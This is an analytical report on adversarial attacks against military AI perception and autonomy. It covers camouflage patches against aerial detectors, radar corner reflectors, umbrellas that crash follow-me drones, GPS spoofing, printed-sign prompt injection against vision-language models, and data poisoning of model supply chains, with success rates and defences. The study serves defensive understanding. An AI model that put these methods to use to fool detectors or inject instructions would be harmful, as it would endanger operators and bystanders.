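A pattern designed to hide any vehicle from any height is weaker than one made for a single image. Shrestha and colleagues attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes around objects. When they computed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, the model missed the vehicle every time. A single printable pattern for all vehicles and heights succeeded on 42 percent of the same images. An enemy needs the single pattern, because nobody can repaint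 a lorry for each frame of a drone's video.

Averaging over more conditions when designing a patch may not help either. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added simulated fog, rain and snow when designing a roof patch. In digital tests, this patch cut a detector's confidence by 54 percent, compared with 73 percent for a patch designed without weather. They conclude that the weather training was unnecessary, but their figures for the detector's overall accuracy support the opposite conclusion, so the question remains unsettled.

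### RAND's Jeep in the desert

The best-known military test comes from RAND, an American research organisation that works for the Pentagon. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable asset from American cameras, radar and radio interception, and tested an attack on each.

For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it, with and without printed patches on the vehicle and along its route. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detectors. In digital tests, where the team pasted the patches into existing images, detection fell to nearly zero. In the desert, the patches had an effect only when the drone flew no higher than about 100 feet (30 metres). Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve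 the pattern.

Even at 100 feet, the software detected the Jeep, but in the examples that Zhang and colleagues show, it reported the Jeep as two objects instead of one. That would make a vehicle count wrong, but an analyst would still know where to look.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) are harsher in the team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, where they call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". The two accounts are fairly consistent, because the drone shot most of its footage from 400 feet, four times the height at which the patches still had some effect.

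Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their experiment. They judged some results by eye, tried only a few of the possible set-ups, and used detectors that nobody had optimised for the test conditions. One of these, trained on satellite images, often mistook the unpatched Jeep for a building. They argue, correctly, that armies will often use models in places that differ from those in the training data. But it is hard to measure how well a patch hides a Jeep from a detector that often fails to recognise the Jeep without one.

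Zhang and colleagues also estimate that hiding something from real reconnaissance distances would take patches at least the size of football fields. That follows if the camera stays the same as the distance grows. But a patch's effect depends on how many pixels the vehicle fills, and a reconnaissance aircraft at 25,000 feet carries a longer lens than a hobby drone. A more lasting problem for patches is that a detector can often recognise a vehicle from fewer pixels than a patch needs to work. An observer can therefore choose a height or zoom at which the vehicle is still recognisable but the pattern is too blurred to work.

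### What later camera tests found

A field test in Australia went better for the attacker. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patches on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from above. Woo and Lee, who reprint the results, give the heights as about 40 and 60 metres, so the patches still worked at twice the height at which RAND's stopped working. The detector's average confidence fell by 25 to 80 percent, depending on the car and the light.

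Lowering a detector's confidence hides a car only if the score falls below the software's threshold for reporting it. If that threshold is 0.5 and a bare car scores 0.95, a 25 percent cut leaves 0.71, and the software still reports the car. An 80 percent cut leaves 0.19, so the software does not report it.

Some of the effect may also have come from simply covering the roof, whatever the pattern. In digital tests on the car park images, a patch of random noise cut the detector's confidence by 51 percent, while the computed patch cut it by 88 percent. The field test compared patched cars only with bare ones, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the computed pattern.

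The most likely reason Du and colleagues' results differ from RAND's is that they computed their patches from images of the same street and car park where they later tested them. RAND's team computed theirs from other collections of images and tested them in a desert. An army defending its own ground could photograph it from above in advance, so its situation would be closer to that of the Australian study. It would still have to learn or guess which model the other side uses.

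Where a patch is placed also affects how well it works. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips laid on the ground around a car cut the detector's confidence by 86 percent, more than a patch on the roof did. In field tests, though, the roof patches worked better. A roof patch moves with the car, while small errors in laying the strips change their alignment with it.

The newest measurements explain much of RAND's result. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues' printable roof patch worked against the segmentation model on 69 percent of vehicles seen from 19 to 30 metres, 18 percent of those seen from 30 to 40 metres, and 4 percent of those seen from 50 to 63 metres. By angle, it worked on 29 percent of vehicles seen from almost straight above and on none seen from more than 60 degrees off the vertical.

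Computed patches had little effect on object detectors, the kind of model RAND tested. Shrestha's team compared each computed patch with an ordinary design of the same size. No computed patch made any of the four detectors fail on more than an extra 2.6 percent of vehicles than the ordinary design did. Between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from having any object on the vehicle's roof. Studies that omit this comparison probably overstate how much computing the design helps.

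Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report better physical results, but on model cars. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 percent against three groups of AI models, using a 1:18 scale car. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100 percent success rate, on a small number of images of an 18-centimetre printed car. The real-world tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale cars.

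A model car close to the camera fills as many pixels as a real one far away, so scale models are a fair test of geometry. They do not reproduce haze, the finish of full-size paint or the motion of a drone. Shrestha and colleagues also photographed model cars, and none of their 21 trials within the simulated range of heights succeeded. These failures are weaker evidence against the patch than they seem, because a patch that worked 12.1 percent of the time, as it did in their comparable simulation, would still fail in all 21 trials about 7 percent of the time.

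Computed patterns also tend to be garish, so one that fools the software may catch a human observer's eye. Recent designs try to fix this. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to deceive both drone-mounted detectors and people as the drone's distance and viewpoint change. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds patterns from a fixed set of colours, much as armies design ordinary camouflage, but explicitly does not claim that these patterns would hide anyone in the field.

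### Does a nearly perfect patch fail every 3.3 seconds?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a clever algorithm could track a moving vehicle even if a patch, whatever its design, hid the vehicle from the detector 99 percent of the time. In video at 30 frames a second, the detector would still pick up the vehicle in 0.3 frames a second on average, or once every 3.3 seconds.

The calculation is correct only if each frame is an independent trial, an assumption the paper states in a footnote. Real frames are not independent, because a thirtieth of a second later the drone has barely moved, the sun is in the same place and the patch fills the same number of pixels. A patch's success depends heavily on height and angle, which change slowly, so it will tend to work for a long stretch and then fail for another.

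A simple model divides the video into blocks and assumes that the patch hides the vehicle throughout 99 percent of them and fails throughout the rest. The vehicle is then visible 1 percent of the time whatever the block length, but the wait until it becomes visible varies greatly with block length.

| Length of each block | Average time between exposures | Chance of at least one exposure in a minute |
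|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | almost 100% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 45% |
| 10 seconds | about 17 minutes | 6% |

Under RAND's assumption, a drone that passes over for one minute would almost certainly detect the vehicle, but it would probably miss it if conditions changed only every ten seconds. However, a vehicle exposed for ten seconds gives software and analysts far more imagery to examine than one exposed for a single frame.

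Isolated detections may not produce a track either. Tracking software links detections from frame to frame and drops an object that it has not seen for some time. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the tracker keeps a lost object for 60 frames, or two seconds. Even if frames are independent, a patch that hides the vehicle in 99 percent of them has a 55 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 60) of hiding it for 60 frames in a row. This tracker would therefore lose the vehicle after more than half of its detections. Keeping lost objects for ten seconds would cut that to 5 percent, but a vehicle at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in that time. The software could still link the two sightings in an empty desert, but in traffic it might link two different cars. An enemy can also attack the tracking step itself. *PapMOT*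 (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this with printed patches that disrupt the matching of objects between frames.

RAND's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason: 99 percent far overstates the attacker's success rate. In the 2026 simulations, the printable roof patch reached 69 percent at the heights where it worked best and almost nothing higher up. A drone that circles a vehicle for several minutes, changing height and angle, should therefore find the vehicle. This argument doesn't help an analyst who has only one satellite photograph, because it depends on seeing the vehicle more than once.

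### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is carried on a moving platform and produces images by day or night and through cloud. People find these images hard to read, so armies have a strong reason to use software to interpret them. That difficulty also means that the people using the software may not notice an attack on it.

Paint does little to a radar image, but an enemy can alter the image with corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back and appear as bright spots. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector one foot wide can appear on radar like an object of 500 square metres.

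They tested reflectors on a computer by adding simulated bright spots to radar images of ten types of military vehicle. They measured the result in mean average precision, the usual score for detectors. A detector's report counts as correct only if it names the right type of vehicle and its box fits the vehicle well enough. To calculate the score, engineers rank the reports for one type from most to least confident. Going down the list, they note the precision (the share of reports so far that are correct) each time the detector finds another real vehicle. They then average those values, counting zero for any vehicle it never finds. If the images contain two tanks and the ranked reports are correct, false, correct, precision is 1 at the first tank and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. The final score is the mean over all vehicle types.

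The detector scored 57 percent on clean images. With a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. The team then retrained the detector on images with centred reflectors, and its score recovered to 56 percent. They concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide, since the defender can retrain the detector to handle them and the bright spots attract attention.

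The score falls when the detector misses a vehicle, but also when it finds one and gets the type or the box wrong, so the drop to 32 percent does not show what share of the vehicles it missed. The team retrained and tested the model with the reflector in the same position, so the recovery does not show that the model would work with the reflector elsewhere, and an enemy who knew about the retraining would move the reflector.

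Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) have since simulated a stronger attack in *SAIPAS*. Their software chooses the positions and directions of several reflectors so that together they fool a classifier from many viewing angles. Four reflectors made the model misidentify the vehicle 69 percent of the time, even though the attacker did not know where the radar would be. The rate was 41 percent with three reflectors and 82 percent with eight. Four reflectors placed at random, but still covering every direction, caused errors only 7 percent of the time, so bright spots alone do not explain the attack's success.

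This weakens RAND's view that AI adds no new vulnerability to radar, but does not overturn it. The model only had to classify a vehicle that someone had already found, so the attack disguises a target but does not hide it. The simulation left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. It also assumed that soldiers could place each reflector precisely. Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on SAR.

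### Voices on the radio

Armies also find targets by intercepting radio traffic. If software can recognise a commander's voice in that traffic, it can help locate the commander. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of disguising a voice against a publicly available speaker-identification model, using recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
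|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The computed attack adds noise too faint for a listener to notice. In a demonstration, transcription software transcribed a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". Simply lowering the recording's sampling rate, which is the number of sound measurements per second, worked far better against speaker identification. A reduction of just 10 percent made identification sharply less successful, and people could not hear the difference.

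This comparison is unfair to the computed attack, because its designers built it to fool transcription software, not the identification model in the test. The resampling result still shows defenders a weakness that an enemy could exploit without knowing any machine learning, or that ordinary equipment could trigger by accident. The team suggest training the model on many sampling rates, or converting every recording to the same low rate first.

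The computed attack also stopped working when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. But the team was less dismissive of voice attacks than of painted patches, citing a newer method, FAKEBOB, that needs only the ability to query a model. FAKEBOB succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of over-the-air tests, although these took place in quiet rooms with the speaker and microphone side by side.

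### What RAND's conclusion leaves out

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacker needs knowledge that is hard to get, and the attack often fails when carried out physically. Older methods are often cheaper and work better. For example, a net or tarpaulin hides a vehicle from people as well as from software. Given the evidence since 2022, this judgement is still reasonable for cameras but less secure for radar.

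This judgement covers only hiding. The team left deception, meaning attacks that create false positives, for later work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. They also excluded attacks in which an intruder alters images inside a computer network, because they reasoned that such an intruder could do worse things.

The first omission matters most for civilians, because a false target endangers whoever is at that spot. The RAND team measure the harm from decoys in analysts' wasted time. That measure is fair if the analysts reject the false report, but if they accept it, people in a bus or a farmhouse may be injured or killed.

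RAND's results don't show that deceiving a detector is as hard as hiding from it, and there is reason to think it is easier. A vehicle must evade the detector in nearly every frame to stay hidden, but a decoy may need to fool it only occasionally. By RAND's arithmetic, a pattern that works in 1 percent of frames would produce a false target every 3.3 seconds. In real video, the frames in which the pattern works come in runs, so the false target would appear less often but stay on the screen longer, which could make it more convincing.

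A computed decoy also does not have to look like a weapon to people. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a computed pattern that led image software to label it a rifle. If the same thing worked from the air, an enemy could put such a pattern on a civilian vehicle without the driver understanding what it was for. None of the studies described here tested this. A person who looked at the image, and not just the label, would have a good chance of spotting the error.

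### Do the defences work?

RAND recommends enlarging or shrinking each image to several scales, passing each version to a model trained for that scale, and combining the answers. A patch that works at one scale should fail at another, so disagreement between the models would alert a human. The 2026 altitude results support this reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the defence. An attacker can respond by averaging over more scales when designing the patch, but this weakens the pattern. Enlarging an image also cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

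Sensor fusion, which combines data from different kinds of sensors, should be harder to fool. A printed pattern that fools a camera doesn't affect radar, and a camera can still see a reflector that confuses radar. RAND considers sensor fusion one of the strongest protections available.

Fusion is weaker when the sensors are more alike. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single printed patch for attacking systems that combine ordinary and infrared cameras. It measured how different printed colours appear in infrared, then used the results to compute one pattern to work on both cameras. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack on the fusion step itself. Fusion relies on both cameras showing an object in the same place, and the attack disrupts that alignment so that their evidence conflicts. One physical object can therefore attack two kinds of camera at once, but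 none of these studies shows one that fools a camera and a radar together. An enemy would probably need to combine two attacks to do that, and both would have to work.

The rule for combining sensor reports also affects how well hiding and decoys work. Suppose an enemy can fool each of two sensors 70 percent of the time, independently, whether by hiding a vehicle or by planting a decoy. If the software reports a target when either sensor sees one, a vehicle stays hidden only 49 percent of the time, but a decoy succeeds 91 percent of the time. If both sensors must agree, a vehicle stays hidden 91 percent of the time and a decoy succeeds 49 percent of the time. A force that tunes its system to find every launcher therefore makes the system easier to fool with decoys. The same trade-off applies when combining models for several scales.

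Several sensors can also fail together without any enemy action. Zhang and colleagues describe how a self-driving Uber test car with a camera, a radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her movement. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The RAND team recommend that software keep tracking an object even when its label changes. This would also help against a patch that makes a detector's labels keep changing.

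Retraining is the defence with the clearest measured success, having brought the radar model back from 32 to 56 percent. It works against an attack that the defender has already found. The RAND team estimate that engineers would need days to weeks to develop a fix and hours to distribute it as a software update, but that finding the attack could depend on luck and spot checks. A successful hiding attack produces no alert, so the defender may not know a fix is needed. A decoy does produce a report that someone can check and add to the training data, but if nobody checks it before a strike, the correction comes too late to protect the people there.

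## How can drones and uncrewed ground vehicles be made to fail?

A self-steering vehicle acts on its software's output, and each movement changes what its sensors record next. If the software misreads one image, the error can therefore grow into a collision or a flight to the wrong place, and an armed vehicle can strike the wrong object. Researchers have deliberately caused some of these failures, but mostly in consumer drones, test vehicles and simulators rather than military systems.

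### From sensing to steering

*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes a drone as consisting of sensors, a flight controller, motors and a radio link to a ground station, where a person plans and supervises the flight. If the vehicle is partly autonomous, onboard software repeats a loop many times a second. It reads the sensors, picks out objects, estimates the vehicle's position and speed, and maps obstacles and open ground. It then plans a path and turns it into commands for the motors or wheels.

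In a test on still images, a wrong answer counts once, but in a vehicle's control loop the error can carry over into the next cycle. For example, a drone without satellite navigation may estimate its movement from accelerometers. If one of them reads 0.05 metres per second squared too high, about half a percent of gravity, the position error is half the sensor error multiplied by the square of the time. It reaches 90 metres after one minute and 360 metres after two.

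New observations can also correct an error. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test in which a cheap attack drone used its camera to find a practice target. Light rain blurred the camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone recovered and reached the target. An error does the most damage if the vehicle crashes or detonates before it can recover, or if each wrong output makes the next one worse.

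### Why jamming leads to autonomy

Pilots steer most drones in Ukraine remotely, and jamming can cut the radio link or block satellite navigation. To avoid radio jamming, some units now connect the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the other remedy, "last-mile targeting", in which the pilot selects an object on the video while the link still works and the drone keeps flying towards it by itself after the link fails. Steckler cites a finding that such aids raise the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes remain imprecise.

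Demand for this is likely to grow. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises American forces to assume that they will have poor connections or none in most future operations.

When the link fails, the drone also loses the operator who might notice a mistake. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that onboard target recognition can lock on from up to 2 kilometres away. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 72 seconds to cover that distance. In that time, a bus could stop beside the target or the software could switch to another object, and a pilot with no link could not call off the strike.

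The software that takes over is also weaker than the best available. Steckler reports that the top detection models for small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Much of Ukraine's visual AI builds on free, public software such as the detector YOLOv8, according to the Kyiv Independent. An enemy can download the same software and design attacks against it, although those attacks may work less well against Ukraine's versions, which developers train on their own data.

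### Following the wrong object

A tracking model starts with a picture of the object to follow. In each new video frame, it proposes several boxes where the object might be, and the software uses the box with the highest confidence score. A follow-me drone then turns to keep that box in the centre of the frame. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, because the person is normally moving away, and if the box grows, the drone backs up.

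Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, exploited this rule with a patterned umbrella. The person whom the drone is following opens the umbrella and points it at the camera, and the tracker's box shrinks to a small part of the pattern. An object's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance, so the drone's final distance is:

final distance = starting distance × (width of the false box / width of the true box).

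If the false box is half as wide as the true one, a drone that starts 12 metres away should stop at 6 metres, where the false box is as wide as the true one was at the start. To bring the drone closer, Xie and colleagues designed a pattern that makes the box shrink further as the camera approaches.

They tested this with full knowledge of the tracking model. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forwards by hand until the box returned to its original size, repeating the test from seven starting distances. The progressive patterns brought the drone within half a metre, the distance that counted as a crash, every time on both models the team tried them on, while the ordinary patterns never did. The team also reports 100 percent success at bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but this means less because some trials started closer than that, at distances as short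 as 6 metres (the longest was 12).

The team then flew three commercial drones whose software they had not seen, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%; never crashed |
| DJI Neo | about 2 metres | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 metres | Crashed in 80% |

Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about a quarter to almost nine-tenths. Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger DJI model avoided crashes because it checks its tracking more carefully before it moves.

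Only one of the printed umbrellas deceived the commercial drones, so the pattern mattered. The successful pattern looks somewhat like a standing person. In digital tests on the tracker the team designed it for, ordinary photographs of people did about as well, scoring 46 percent against the pattern's 42 percent. An enemy might therefore succeed with just a photograph of a person, but the team did not test this on the commercial drones.

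Software can check whether a tracked box moves as a pedestrian's box normally would. In digital tests, one such check detected 61 percent of the original attacks but only 3 percent of those redesigned to evade it.

The umbrella threatens a drone that keeps its distance, such as one following a suspect. Drawing an attack drone closer achieves nothing, because it is supposed to reach its target. For bystanders, the dangerous failure is when the drone switches its lock to something else. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The institute treats this as a technical problem, not an attack.

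### Misjudging distance

Some vehicles estimate distance with a single camera. One picture does not contain enough information to determine the distance of every point, so a model learns to infer it from cues such as size, shading and perspective. An enemy can disturb those cues while leaving an object visible to people.

Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, projected computed patterns of light onto a real object. They photographed each attempt and used the result to choose the next pattern, so the search accounted for the actual projector, camera and surroundings. The depth-estimation model misjudged distances so badly that parts of the object disappeared from its output. The experiment showed that perception can fail but did not show a vehicle crashing, and the paper's summary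 gives no success rate. The method is less useful outdoors because the projector has to compete with daylight.

A wrong distance estimate can lead the planner to cause a collision. Suppose a ground vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 15 metres to stop. If the model doubles every distance, an obstacle that appears to be 15 metres away is really 7.5 metres away when the software begins to react. The vehicle covers 5 metres before it starts braking and hits the obstacle at almost 9 metres per second. A radar or laser scanner that measures distance directly could prevent this, if the software gives its reading enough weight.

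The same kind of error could lead a vehicle to treat a ditch as level ground, but there is much less physical evidence on terrain. Studies of attacks on distance estimates have focused on cars and road scenes. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) examines interference at the camera lens, where a scratch could affect everything the camera captures. An enemy would need access to the vehicle to scratch the lens, but ordinary wear could cause a similar fault.

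### False position signals

Jamming stops a vehicle from using satellite signals to find its position. Spoofing sends it false signals, so it calculates the wrong position. Spoofing can be worse because the vehicle may continue its mission with no sign of trouble.

Navigation software usually predicts the vehicle's position from its motion sensors, then corrects the prediction when a satellite position arrives:

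new estimate = prediction + K × (satellite position − prediction).

Here K is the weight the software gives to the satellite data. The software also checks the gap in brackets and raises an alarm if it is too large. Suppose K is 0.2, the alarm sounds at 3 metres, and an enemy keeps every false position 1 metre east of the prediction. Each correction moves the estimate 0.2 metres too far east. At five corrections a second, the error reaches 60 metres after a minute without triggering the alarm. The autopilot compensates by flying west, so the drone ends up 60 metres west of its route while its estimate remains on the route.

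A monitor that averaged the gaps over time could detect that they all pointed the same way. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) therefore used a computer search to find false signals that did the most damage while remaining hard to detect. The target was a simulated quadcopter with a learned navigation model, flying among other moving aircraft.

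The attacks cut mission success from about 98 percent to 28–29 percent and raised the collision rate from 2 percent to 70–72 percent. One detector had distinguished a cruder attack from normal flight almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing against the new attacks. Another detector, which examined whole flights, raised the alarm in nearly every flight under the cruder attack but in only 10 to 15 percent under the new ones.

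These results show that a position error can pass a statistical check and still cause a learned model to steer a drone into another aircraft. How often spoofing would succeed in the field remains unclear, because the simulation inserts the chosen error directly into the position data. A real attacker would have to override the satellite signals that a moving drone receives, often without knowing exactly where the drone is.

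Drones can navigate with cameras instead of satellites, using software that compares the ground below with stored images and landmarks. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* describes this method as already in use. razomua.media's *Drone That Cannot Be Jammed* reports a claim by the Ukrainian manufacturer Perun that its optical system detects false satellite signals and switches to autonomous navigation with an error of up to 5 percent. If that means 5 percent of the distance flown, a 20-kilometre flight could end a kilometre from its destination. Optical navigation also works less well in poor visibility, and Steckler notes that low-flying drones have fewer reference images than aircraft at high altitude.

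### Printed instructions

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Developers hope that such models will help vehicles handle unusual situations that engineers have not written rules for. The model might receive a camera image and the question "What should the car do?", and answer "stop". Other software then applies the brakes.

A sign in front of the camera can influence the model's answer. This is a physical form of prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions that an attacker has placed in material it reads. The model needs to read real road signs, so engineers cannot simply make it ignore all text.

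*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) found that a sign's wording alone is often not enough to mislead a model. In one driving test, people were crossing the road, and the model correctly chose to stop despite a sign that read "Proceed". After the team changed the sign's colours but not its text, the model chose to proceed. Their method searches for wording and appearance together, including font, size and position, to find signs that work across several images of a scene.

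In simulation, the signs succeeded in up to 95.5 percent of tests on an aerial tracking system, 81.8 percent on a driving system and 72.8 percent on drones looking for an emergency landing site. The highest success rate on a real robotic vehicle, tested in varying light and from different viewpoints, was at least 87 percent. The signs worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mix of English and Spanish.

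The attacker in these tests did not know the model's weights but could query the model and knew its task and its developers' standing instructions. An enemy would find this access and information harder to get for a military vehicle than for a commercial product. Perhaps few military vehicles are exposed to such attacks yet. Steckler reports that systems combining images with language-based reasoning remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations, and that reasoning models on drones take far longer to decide than combat allows.

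A separate safety system could limit the damage. For example, the brakes could engage when a laser scanner detects a person ahead, even if the language model recommends driving on. This would stop a car that had accepted the "Proceed" sign, but it would not keep a drone from landing on a roof that the enemy controls, because a safe landing involves no collision.

### Failures without an enemy

In the 2018 Uber crash described in the previous section, the software discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement every time it relabelled her. Investigators considered the road adequately lit that evening, but the camera did not detect her until two seconds before impact.

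Zhang and colleagues drew on the official inquiry to explain why the laser scanner and radar did not save her. The software apparently relied on individual sensors as detections arrived, rather than combining their data. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary.

The software changed its label for the woman at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, so each label lasted an average of no more than 0.8 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, which makes a crossing path obvious, but only about 1.1 metres in 0.8 seconds. When the software identified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would enter the car's path.

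The extra sensors had collected useful evidence, but the original software discarded an object's previous positions. Uber later changed the software to keep them, and the inquiry reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

The available evidence on uncrewed ships also concerns ordinary error. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, which builds them, told Steckler that they still detect whales and groups of dolphins less well than people do because developers have too little training data. They might miss a low, dark boat for the same reason, and an enemy could choose boats that are rare in the training data. But Gray's account does not show that anyone has tried this.

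### Strikes on the wrong object

The harm from a failure depends on what the vehicle carries and what is around it. If a net catches a reconnaissance drone, its operator loses the machine, and the enemy may learn from the wreck. A supply vehicle that follows false position data doesn't deliver its load, and soldiers waiting for ammunition may be harmed as a result. An armed drone that strikes the wrong object may kill or injure civilians.

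On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage that AI had chosen the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that the investigators found an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software whose code they could still read.

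These accounts do not describe anyone manipulating the drone, so on the evidence so far this was not an adversarial failure. The software may also have recognised its target correctly. If the Russian operators wanted the drone to attack petrol stations, it selected the kind of target they intended and failed in the final approach. Ukraine is a party to the war, but the recovered code supports its claim better than the drone's flight path alone would.

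### Camouflaged targets and the final decision

Ukrainian developers say their software, Clarity, can find objects that people might miss. It analyses reconnaissance images and recognises camouflaged equipment and traces of enemy activity, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *AI capable of detecting camouflaged Russian positions developed in Ukraine* (2025). The developers trained it on 100,000 images, many from YouTube. A person still compiles the final report, to avoid errors and omissions.

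Other products run on the drone itself. The company ZIR System told Euromaidan Press that its software detects equipment hidden in forests and recognises targets from 150 to 800 metres away, depending on their type. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his company's software stays locked on to vehicles passing through shadows and soldiers hiding under trees. Simpler trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose it when the light changes, but his software recognises the object. He said that in one brigade's preliminary results, the share of drones hitting their targets rose from 20 to 80 percent.

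These are manufacturers' claims about detection and hits, and they don't cover false alarms. Software sensitive enough to report a vehicle from a few visible edges under branches may also report tractors, wrecks and decoys. The 80 percent figure could include many hits on objects the pilot had misidentified. Kate Bondar of CSIS suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. She told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian, partly because most of its training images come from cheap analogue cameras.

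That limitation is a strong reason to keep a person in charge of choosing targets. ZIR System's software can track several objects but leaves the operator to choose among them. The Fourth Law's module also strikes a target that the operator has selected, Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports in *The Fourth Law*. Litnarovych reports in *No Hiding for Russian Troops as Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain AI Vision* that DevDroid's ground robots use three cameras and AI to help operators identify targets. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone-guidance company Sine Engineering, said his company was not pursuing full autonomy. He pointed out that Tesla, with far greater resources, had worked on self-driving for ten years without making a product that people could be sure of.

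Some developers are less cautious. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy will multiply the force of Ukraine's small attack drones a hundredfold, though he says mass deployment is still far off. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on targets and strikes. But according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said in March that they were using Bumblebee drones, which can work with or without a pilot.

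The phrase "final decision" can also mislead, because with last-mile targeting the pilot decides before the last part of the flight, and jamming may then prevent them from changing their mind. The pilot's choice protects against software selecting a civilian car, but the tracker could still switch from a tank to a civilian car ten seconds later. A drone could reduce that risk by abandoning the attack when its target's appearance or path changes abruptly. An enemy could try to trigger this rule to protect the tank, so the developer would have to accept more failed missions in exchange for fewer strikes on the wrong object.

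## What can an enemy do to a model before it is used?

An enemy can corrupt a model months or years before it reaches a drone or a targeting system, by tampering with the data or ready-made parts developers use to build it. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in road-sign detectors and language models, and ordinary tests did not reveal them. The same kind of attack worked poorly in a Dutch experiment on military vehicles.

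### Who handles a military model?

Developers of military image models usually start with a base model that someone else has trained on general images, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the objects that matter to the force. Building military detectors without public datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible, according to *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO.

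| Stage | Who could interfere | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Images the force collects | Enemy troops | Presence where the cameras are pointed |
| Labelling | A dishonest or coerced contractor | A job at the labelling firm, or a stolen login |
| Public datasets | Anyone who can post or edit material online | An internet connection |
| Downloaded base models | The publisher, or someone who takes over its account | The ability to publish a model that developers will choose |
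| Updates from the field | Enemy troops, or an intruder in the network | Presence in front of the sensors, or a break-in |

A labeller who marks tanks as lorries can damage a model without altering any images. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that the feasibility of this is less studied than that of poisoning the web.

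Some public image datasets are only lists of web links. Whoever gains control of a linked address can swap the image after the dataset's makers have checked it. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites research showing that attackers could manipulate Wikipedia and the image collection LAION at low cost. Military developers also use open sources. For example, the makers of Ukraine's Clarity software used YouTube, where anyone can upload a video.

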